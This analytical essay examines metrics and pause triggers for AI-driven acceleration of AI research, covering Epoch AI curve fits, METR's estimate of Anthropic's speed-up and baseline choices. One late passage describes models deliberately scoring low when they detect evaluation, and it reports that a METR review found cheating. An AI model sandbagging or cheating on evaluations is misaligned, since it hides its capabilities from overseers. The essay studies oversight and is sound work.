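An auditor can try to count only output that matters, but the count will then take longer or cover less. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are a good test of this approach. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents 722 of them, all from a model it had not released. Many come with computer-checkable proofs in Lean.

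A raw count gives a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, the same weight as the least important of the other 721 manuscripts. OpenAI could also have changed the count by combining related results into fewer manuscripts or splitting them into more. Because it published them all on one day, a monthly count shows a huge spike in October, however long the model had been working on them.

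Weighting papers by citations would give all 722 a value of zero on the day they appeared, and mathematicians might take years to cite even the good ones. Citations also inflate. If the number of papers doubles and each cites as many others as before, total citations double even if the papers are no better. An auditor could rescale citations so that every year has the same total, but then the weighted count could never speed up. User adoption is a faster signal, and Demirer and colleagues needed only three months of data after each app's launch. But the tools that matter most in an AI company are internal research tools, which have no public users.

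Counting only verified results causes much less delay where a computer can do the checking. This would leave out those of the 722 manuscripts that lack Lean proofs, which OpenAI says could contain errors. Some of these may be important, but they would not be counted until somebody translated them into Lean. If translation became easier, a backlog of old results could enter the count at once and look like an acceleration. Verification also shows only that a theorem is true, and a computer can prove endless trivial theorems. In most other fields, checking a result means repeating the experiment, which can cost as much as the original.

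The best protection against worthless output is to count solutions to problems that experts listed before anyone had solved them, such as Epoch AI's 68 open Erdős problems. Extra manuscripts then add nothing to the count unless they settle a listed problem. But the count also excludes good answers to questions that nobody had listed, and like a benchmark score, it has a ceiling and rises in uneven steps.

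A selective count is also small, which makes it noisy. Suppose AI systems solve an average of three listed problems a quarter, with each solution independent of the others and no change in pace. There is then about a 27 per cent chance that one quarter's count will be at least double the previous quarter's. With an average of 30 a quarter, the chance falls below 1 per cent, but the systems would exhaust a list of 68 problems in about seven months.

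## What the metrics showed from 2023 to 2026

Progress on most of the available metrics sped up in 2024, around the time developers began to release reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The evidence for a second speed-up, since late 2025, comes mainly from one company's internal data. Whether either speed-up would have triggered a pause depends on the baseline and on whether a sudden jump in scores counts as a faster pace.

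### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs. Epoch AI built the last two with the same kind of S-curve as the ECI, but used results on individual questions. It then fitted eight curves to each metric as functions of t, the time since the first observation.

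| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two straight lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each type |
| Line with at most one break | – | Can change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
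| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Goes to infinity at the date t₀ |

Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, an exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on scores that it had left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted them to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured their prediction errors over the next six months. It then added later observations one at a time, refitting and retesting the curves after each. It chose the curve with the smallest average error. Epoch AI also dropped parts of the data to see whether the best curve changed.

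Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because a period with many models gets more weight in the fit. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. In one, it drew a line between successive record scores and gave every day equal weight. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

From 2023 onwards, three of the four metrics accelerated relative to a single straight line. A pair of straight lines fit best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single metric, several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Two straight lines imply that the pace rose once and then held, while a hyperbola implies that it will keep rising.

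A trigger written in 2023 could not have used the two lines, because nobody knew then that reasoning models would form a separate group. The cause of the change is also unclear, because within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and to have models write out their reasoning.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may be the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have recently trained for. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace might not show up in it.

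The speed-up may be narrower than its appearance in three of the four metrics suggests. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. The metrics also overlap, because the ECI includes many mathematics benchmarks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

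### A 90 per cent rise or more than a doubling

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how much its own index sped up, and only one of them would fire a trigger set at twice the baseline. In the first analysis, Epoch AI looked for a date at which the slope changed and found a 90 per cent rise in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, which is just short of a doubling. In the second, it sorted the models by type and found 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, a 2.3-fold difference that would fire the trigger.

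The recent pace is almost the same in both analyses, so most of the disagreement is about the baseline. The first analysis compares two years with the previous two, which include the jump of about 7 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The second starts its line for non-reasoning models at GPT-4, leaving out that jump. The record rose by less than half a point in almost a year after GPT-4, which makes the baseline slow and the later speed-up large.

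The second analysis also compares types of model rather than periods of time. Its trend line for non-reasoning models extends to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months after the first reasoning models came out. Neither slope includes the jump between the two types. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, compared with 130.0 for the best earlier model, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the older pace. A trigger based only on the record score would count this jump as progress.

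Suppose an auditor ignored the types, used the record scores in the second analysis and started the baseline with GPT-4. The record rose by 1.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 16 points a year from then until June 2026. Progress would appear to have sped up twelvefold, enough to meet OpenAI's fivefold multiple. That figure is unreliable because the uncertainty in GPT-4's score is several times larger than the whole gain in the baseline period. But someone who wanted a trigger to fire could defend GPT-4 as a natural starting point.

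The estimated speed-up in the time horizon also depends on how the trend is fitted. When Epoch AI fitted a single trend with one change in slope, the slope rose by 40 per cent in October 2024. When it fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

After the change in 2024, the ECI rose at a steady pace. The record score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). A trigger with its baseline in the first period would not have fired during the second.

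The steady stretch may have ended in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. GPT-5 has 150 points in every version of the index, and from there the record rose 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 a year, which is 1.3 times the earlier pace. Measured from Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI had scored at 162.5, the gain is 11.5 points in about five months, or nearly twice the earlier pace. That comparison is less reliable because the two scores come from different versions of the index, and GPT-4's score differs by 4 points between them. Globaia leaves open whether the November score is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

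### Five times the baseline for three months

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a numerical test to cover the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model would cross the threshold if it made AI progress run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

The multiple comes from OpenAI, whose threshold requires a fivefold pace for "several months". Anthropic's requires a twofold pace and measures it over a year. Anterola and colleagues took "several" to mean three and showed that the two rules then demand the same amount of extra progress, meaning progress beyond what the baseline pace would have brought. If a metric normally rises by r₀ points a year, and a developer keeps up k times that pace for T years, the extra progress is

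(k − 1) × r₀ × T.

Twice the pace for one year puts the developer 1 × r₀ × 1 ahead of the trend, and five times the pace for a quarter of a year puts it 4 × r₀ × ¼ ahead. Both equal r₀, or one year of progress at the trend rate. If the metric grows exponentially instead, the developer's score is e^((k − 1) × r₀ × T) times the trend, which is also the same for both rules.

The total progress differs, because a developer that reaches Anthropic's threshold has made two years' worth of progress in a year, while one that reaches OpenAI's has made 15 months' worth in three months. The derivation also assumes equal baselines, but OpenAI compares with 2024, while the older Anthropic baseline that Anterola and colleagues used covered 2018 to 2024. If the pace in 2024 was already 1.5 times the longer average, OpenAI's rule requires 1.5 times as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

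Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because producing the same extra progress in less time takes more capable AI. They wanted a minimum that all three companies had implicitly accepted, and Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to include the fivefold version. However, under this version a developer could progress at four times the trend indefinitely without crossing the threshold, even though it would get another year ahead of the trend every four months.

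To apply the test, an auditor compares a company's newest record-setting model with its most recent record-setting model that is at least three months older. The recent rate is the difference between their scores divided by the time between their dates, and it must be at least five times the baseline. Because this rate is an average over the interval, one large jump can satisfy the test. Ideally, the dates should be when each model became available inside the company, but often only the release date is public.

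A model's score on the test reflects research that people and older models did before it existed. Its own effect on research will appear only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues see this delay as a reason for companies to accept the test, since progress will probably be even faster once the new model is doing research, but the delay is a drawback for a trigger meant to give early warning.

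### The Claude Mythos Preview calculation

Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. They took the scores from a chart in its system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model.

| Model | Score | Days before Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 161 | 0 |

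Opus 4.6 was less than three months older than Mythos Preview, so they measured from Opus 4.5:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.

For the baseline they used the step from Claude 3 Opus, with 122 points, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 138, which took 357 days:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year.

The ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. Anthropic gained 16 points in each step, taking 357 days for the first and 134 for the second. To reach a ratio of five in 134 days, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead raises the ratio to 3.29, still below five.

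Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that scores read from a chart are imprecise. If each of the four scores could be a point too high or too low, the ratio lies between 2.1 and 3.4. Anywhere in that range, it fails the fivefold test but exceeds Anthropic's multiple of two. However, the faster pace had lasted less than five months. By the formula for extra progress, Anthropic was about 0.6 years ahead of its trend, short of the full year that both companies' rules require.

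Other estimates of the jump differed. The writer Benjamin Todd used the version of the chart in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card to estimate that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months, a 2.7-fold speedup. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, has a higher estimate in its title but gives two reasons to discount it. First, Mythos Preview apparently belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus series, and if Anthropic trained it with unusually much computation, later models could fall back to a slower pace. The post's guess of about 10²⁷ training operations would be close to the industry's long-run trend but could still be above Anthropic's own. Second, Anthropic may prepare its models more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's.

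### Anthropic's version of the index

The scores in the Mythos calculation come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, often called the AECI. Anthropic uses a different selection of benchmarks and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The difference affects the measured rate of progress as well as the scores themselves. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's index rose by about 7 points and Epoch AI's by 5.

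Anthropic's system cards have reported increasing speed-ups. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7-fold.

Outside reviewers did not audit the earlier figure. METR (2026) contributed a preliminary evaluation to the Opus 5.5 card, based partly on five tasks run during ten working days of access to the model. METR assessed whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic, but did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

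Anthropic interpreted these trends cautiously in its public risk report in August, which acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

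We can conclude that a factor of 1.97 is below the threshold only if the estimate is accurate to within 2 per cent, and nobody claims that it is. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but whether the models were dangerous is a separate question from whether progress crossed the threshold.

### METR's two slopes

METR's assessment of November 2026 is the most detailed outside measurement of one developer's pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

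METR fitted one slope to Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those since. According to Globaia, the slope on Anthropic's index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a 1.9-fold speed-up. In passages that thezvi quotes, METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

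The 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it assumes a fixed method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean progress had hardly sped up, to 2.9.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express identifies three of them by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Thezvi notes that someone with only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. A trigger that counts only released models would therefore have had weaker and later evidence of acceleration.

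The speed-up shrinks to 1.4-fold when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case some of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. That would make the starting level look too high and the progress since then too small, so 1.4 would be too low.

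Anterola and colleagues suggested checking whether a break in the trend of AI progress coincides with a break in the inputs, such as training computation. METR had the internal data for this check and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

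On that estimate, AI's own contribution falls short of a doubling. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose analysis Globaia summarises, converted METR's numbers into a speed-up of about 1.7-fold from AI alone. This is close to 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. A trigger that required AI alone to double the pace would not have fired. Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI plausibly account for much of the doubling. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

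METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The evidence that Anthropic redacted might not settle the matter either, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

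These results fall far short of the fivefold test, but they come close to the amount of extra progress the test is based on. A year at 1.9 times the baseline puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its trend, and METR's interval corresponds to 0.5 to 1.8 years. The two company rules that Anterola and colleagues treated as equivalent would therefore lead to different results. Anthropic has roughly met its own rule but could continue at this pace for a decade without meeting OpenAI's.

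METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when Epoch AI found the first change of pace in the ECI. The two speed-ups are therefore largely separate, and METR is comparing the present with a period that was already fast. If Anthropic's models had also sped up by 90 per cent in 2024, their pace in late 2026 would be about 3.6 times their pace before the 2024 speed-up.

### A jump or a faster pace

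Fitting two straight lines to the scores can make a one-time jump look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose a developer's scores rise by 15 points a year, except that one new model adds an extra 14 points at once. The total gain that year is 29 points, which matches METR's recent slope, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump. A company could produce such a jump by introducing a larger class of model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

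dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to examine this possibility. The pseudonymous author agrees with METR that a jump alone does not explain the scores, but finds that they fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That would be about 24 points a year instead of 29. A twofold trigger would not fire on this reading, even though the developer's models were just as capable.

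The unreleased models in the redrawn chart may also add little independent evidence. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than 2 points. The author infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the two models in each pair are not independent observations, and a margin of error that treated them as independent would be too narrow.

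Three writers for the publication Scheme argue, in an article Globaia cites, that a one-time jump fits METR's data just as well as a process in which each gain speeds up the next. They consider a case in which one larger training run caused the jump and the true speed-up is between 1.2 and 1.5. METR's finding about training computation is evidence against this case, though outsiders cannot examine most of the data behind that finding.

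Even if the pace did double, it is unclear whether it will keep rising. If it stays at twice the old level, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress. If AI's contribution grows as the models improve, 2027 will bring four to five years' worth, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Three months before METR's report, even the group's most optimistic forecaster put the chance of a pace as fast as METR found at less than 4 per cent. That surprise is a reason to take the higher forecast seriously, but the group calls its analysis highly preliminary.

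The next few models should help show which of these explanations is right. Anthropic's scores would go back to rising about 15 points a year after a one-time jump, keep rising about 29 points a year if the doubling lasts, and rise faster still if the process is self-reinforcing. But Anthropic has since postponed its next main training run by at least six weeks. The delay will postpone the evidence and lower the measured slope, regardless of AI's effect on the company's research.

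## Writing the metric into a trigger

METR could get any speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic by varying its method of analysis. A research report can present that range as a caveat, but if a rule that can halt a company leaves the method open, each side can pick the one that gives the answer it wants. The parties therefore have to agree on the method before the scores exist.

### Choices to make in advance

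The rule should contain the formula that turns test results into the metric, including any logarithm. An index such as the ECI should be measured in points on a named version. Time horizons should be measured in doublings, unless the parties believe that every extra hour creates the same amount of safety work. Percentage scores should be converted to log-odds, and used only within limits such as 10 to 90 per cent, because near 0 or 100 per cent a single problem can change the log-odds a lot.

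The rule also has to specify whose models count. METR's estimate was 1.9 for Anthropic alone but 1.4 with other developers included, so in the same month a trigger for one company and a trigger for the whole industry could differ on whether to pause. Other details to settle are whether unreleased models count, which date represents each model, how much computation a model may use per answer, and how to score runs in which the model cheats.

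A test that nears saturation needs a successor, and the auditor has to convert between the two scales. The conversion requires at least two models that scored in the middle range of both tests. Suppose two such models differ by 0.8 units of log-odds on the old test and 1.2 on the new one. One old unit then equals 1.5 new units, so a baseline of 2 old units a year becomes 3 new units a year. An auditor who skipped the conversion would mistake a steady pace for a 1.5-fold speed-up. Any error in the conversion factor becomes an error in the measured speed-up, so the two tests should run side by side until many models have taken both.

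### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose a metric gains 10 points in the first year and 5 points more each year after that.

| Year | Points gained | Relative to the previous year | Relative to year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

A twofold trigger with a fixed baseline fires in year 3. If the baseline is always the previous year, the trigger never fires, and it gets further from firing every year even though progress keeps speeding up.

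When the rate grows by a constant percentage, a trigger with a moving baseline fires either immediately or never. If the rate multiplies by g every year and the trigger compares it with the rate L years earlier, the ratio is always g^L. A twofold trigger that looks back one year requires the rate to double every year. The required growth falls to 41 per cent a year if the trigger looks back two years, and to 26 per cent if it looks back three. With a fixed baseline, the ratio after t years is g^t, so any constant growth eventually sets off the trigger. A twofold trigger fires after 1.7 years if the rate grows at 50 per cent a year, and after 7.3 years at 10 per cent.

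A fixed baseline becomes outdated as its tests saturate and developers withdraw its models. An unusual baseline period also distorts every later comparison. Infobae reports that METR warned Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look too large. Earlier speed-ups since the baseline also count towards the threshold. If ECI growth sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, a trigger set at twice the pace before that date would need a further speed-up of only about 5 per cent.

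A fixed baseline also gives a company no way to reset the trigger. If the pace doubles and stays there, the trigger keeps firing even after the company has put in place the safeguards that the pause was meant to give it time to build. The parties could let an outside body move the baseline after reviewing those safeguards. Updating the baseline automatically instead would bring back the problem of the moving baseline.

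### A simulated doubling

Even after every choice is fixed, an auditor has to tell a real change of pace from noise. Ho and colleagues tested how well their index could do this on simulated data. In each simulation, the ability of AI models rose at a constant rate until a certain year and at a faster constant rate afterward, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose steadily. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these two trends and estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone, as they do for real models. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimated abilities, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

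With a moderate amount of noise, a twofold acceleration affecting all models was detectable within two or three months. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the moderate level to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did, so a speed-up at one company would take longer to show up in an index of the whole industry than a speed-up across all companies.

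The method also raised many false alarms. On average, it reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 per cent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Estimating the date of the bend from the data probably contributed, because random noise could then look like a bend at any of many dates. The method may perform worse in practice, because the simulated scores followed the same S-curve that the researchers used to analyse them, and real scores follow it only roughly.

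If the pace really doubles in ten of 100 periods, a method that catches all ten and has a false-positive rate of 38 per cent will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90. Fewer than one alarm in four will be real. Pausing work at every alarm would be worthwhile only if catching one real doubling justified 3.4 needless pauses. Someone who expects a doubling to lead quickly to catastrophe could accept that, but companies and governments would probably stop obeying the rule after the second or third false alarm.

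Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that analysts check repeatedly as it comes in. On real data, their method estimated the April 2024 acceleration at 1.95-fold, so a twofold trigger would have missed it.

### Longer windows

Measuring progress over a longer window reduces false alarms but also delays real alarms. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year and an auditor gets one new score a month, with a random error of 2 points. If the auditor fits a straight line to the scores from the last T years, the error in its slope is roughly 2/T^1.5 points a year, so doubling the window cuts the error by almost two thirds.

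The auditor should set the alarm threshold below the doubled pace of 30 points a year, because an alarm set at exactly 30 would miss a real doubling about half the time. The table uses 22.5, halfway between the normal pace of 15 and the doubled pace.

| Window | Chance of a false alarm at one check | Typical delay after a real doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 10% | 3 months |
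| 9 months | 0.8% | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | Under 0.01% | 6 months |

The fitted slope reaches the halfway mark when half the scores come from after the change, so the delay is half the window. With a 12-month window, the delay is six months, during which the company makes a year's worth of normal progress.

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one check can still be too high for a permanent rule. With the six-month window and two checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 63 per cent. Actual errors would also shrink more slowly than in the table as the window lengthens, because frontier models do not arrive every month and a longer window does not average out an error that affects many scores at once, such as a flaw in a widely used benchmark.

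### Combining several metrics

Using several metrics can also reduce errors. Suppose a trigger uses three metrics, each with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling and a 10 per cent chance of giving a false alarm.

| The trigger fires when | Real doublings caught | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metric accelerates | 99% | 27% | 19% |
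| At least two accelerate | 90% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three accelerate | 51% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The first two columns of results assume that the metrics err independently. In the last column, a shared fault makes all three give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and their other false alarms are independent. Requiring all three to agree then leaves 50 times as many false alarms as it would if all their errors were independent.

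The available metrics share faults because they are based on some of the same models and benchmarks. If developers trained their models to do well on the shared benchmarks, several metrics could rise together.

Requiring every metric to accelerate also lets a single slow metric block the trigger. WeirdML would have done so in 2024 because it showed no speed-up. A saturated metric blocks the trigger permanently. If one of the three metrics is saturated, a rule that requires two to accelerate has to rely on both of the others, and the share of real doublings it catches falls from 90 to 64 per cent. The rule must therefore specify when a metric stops counting.

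A metric based on different data would help more than another benchmark index. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a metric that developers could share. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics.

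Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. That would be a level-based trigger, but a trigger could also track how fast log-perplexity falls. Log-perplexity and the ECI would have given very different results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the company's progress in that time came from work done after pre-training. Log-perplexity would therefore have blocked a trigger in 2024, when the ECI sped up, and set one off in 2026, when log-perplexity began to fall steeply.

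Developers also divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes the score even if two models predict equally well. Measuring the error per character would remove that difference, but all developers would still have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly be a measurement artefact.

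### Keeping the measured rate down

Once a metric can trigger a pause, a company has a reason to influence it. The company can do so without falsifying any score, for example by delaying each release longer than the last.

| Model | Score | Ready inside the company | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| B | 165 | Month 6 | Month 8 |
| C | 180 | Month 12 | Month 18 |

The company gained 30 points a year measured by when its models were ready, but only 20 points a year measured by when they were released. If the baseline is 15, the ratios are 2 and 1.3. Delaying all three models equally would not have changed the slope, which falls only if the delay grows from one model to the next. A growing delay lowers the slope even when there are good reasons for it. When Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models in November 2026, any metric that relied on release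 dates was bound to show slower progress, whatever happened inside the company.

A company that chooses its own benchmarks could leave out the ones where its newest models improved most. It could also raise the baseline by retesting the last model of the baseline period with better software. If this lifts the baseline rate from 15 to 18 points a year, a current rate of 30 is only 1.7 times the baseline instead of twice. An auditor can prevent this by using the same software for every model or by freezing the baseline scores.

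Models may also score below their ability if they can tell that they are being evaluated and training has given them a reason to score low. This distorts the measured rate of progress when the shortfall begins with a particular model, since a constant shortfall would cancel out. For example, suppose the normal gain is 15 points per model. If a new model is 30 points more capable than its predecessor but scores 15 points below its ability, the metric shows a normal gain even though the pace has doubled.

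In 2025, METR checked GPT-5 for strategic underperformance by using an AI to review the reasoning the model wrote out during tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped establish that such underperformance was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about its methods gave METR more confidence in the results. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it out honestly and legibly. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested and current auditing methods to become less effective.

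### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator inside the company can detect most of these problems more easily, because they can see unreleased models and when training ended. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

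METR's experience supports the case for access. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. Six months later, with access to unreleased models and internal data, METR could estimate the acceleration itself.

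Voluntary access limits what evaluators can see and publish. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the speed-up. An evaluator who depends on the company's invitation may also hesitate to report a result that would shut it down.

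A trigger could specify in advance what the evaluator must publish, such as the measured ratio, its margin of error and the number of models it is based on. A ratio reveals much less than the details Anthropic redacted, but it could still prompt rivals to hurry if they learned they were falling behind.

Anterola and colleagues argue that all companies should follow the same measurement procedure. If each company uses its own private tests, a company with a weak threshold can claim to be as strict as its competitors, which gives them a reason to weaken their own. A common procedure makes the thresholds comparable, but enforcing them would require a body that can audit companies and impose consequences.

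### Does the cause matter?

Anthropic's threshold and Davidson's proposal both require AI to be a plausible cause of the speed-up. The main argument for this condition is that a speed-up caused by AI may reinforce itself, since each better model can help build the next. A burst of progress from extra spending ends when the money or chips run out, and a burst from a single new technique ends when researchers have exploited it. Without the condition, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 could have triggered a pause. A company catching up with its rivals by copying them could also trigger one.

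On the other hand, testers and security staff fall behind a fast-moving company whether the speed comes from AI or from a larger budget. The causes are also hard to separate, because a company with more computing power can run more copies of its AI researchers, so the effects of investment and automation multiply. Suppose each alone would make progress 1.42 times as fast, and together they double the pace. A rule that requires AI alone to double the pace would not fire, even though the pace has doubled and AI accounts for half the increase on a logarithmic scale.

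Most of the evidence also comes from companies that would prefer a particular answer. OpenAI says its pre-training progress accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly because of automation, according to The Free Press Journal. No outsider has checked this claim, though it may well be true. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain, even after 11 weeks of access.

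The amount of research AI does unaided doesn't settle whether AI caused a speed-up. Infobae reports that METR's sources at Anthropic said the company's research advanced mainly through people working with AI assistance, yet METR still attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Requiring AI to be the cause does less harm if the company has to prove otherwise. The trigger would then fire on speed alone, and development could resume once an outside evaluator agreed that the speed-up had another cause and was likely to end. Testers and security staff may still fall behind until it does end.

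### Waiting periods

Some proposals slow AI progress without measuring its rate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for American legislation. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to distinguish the everyday use of AI in research, which he accepts, from a process in which each model builds its successor without human intervention.

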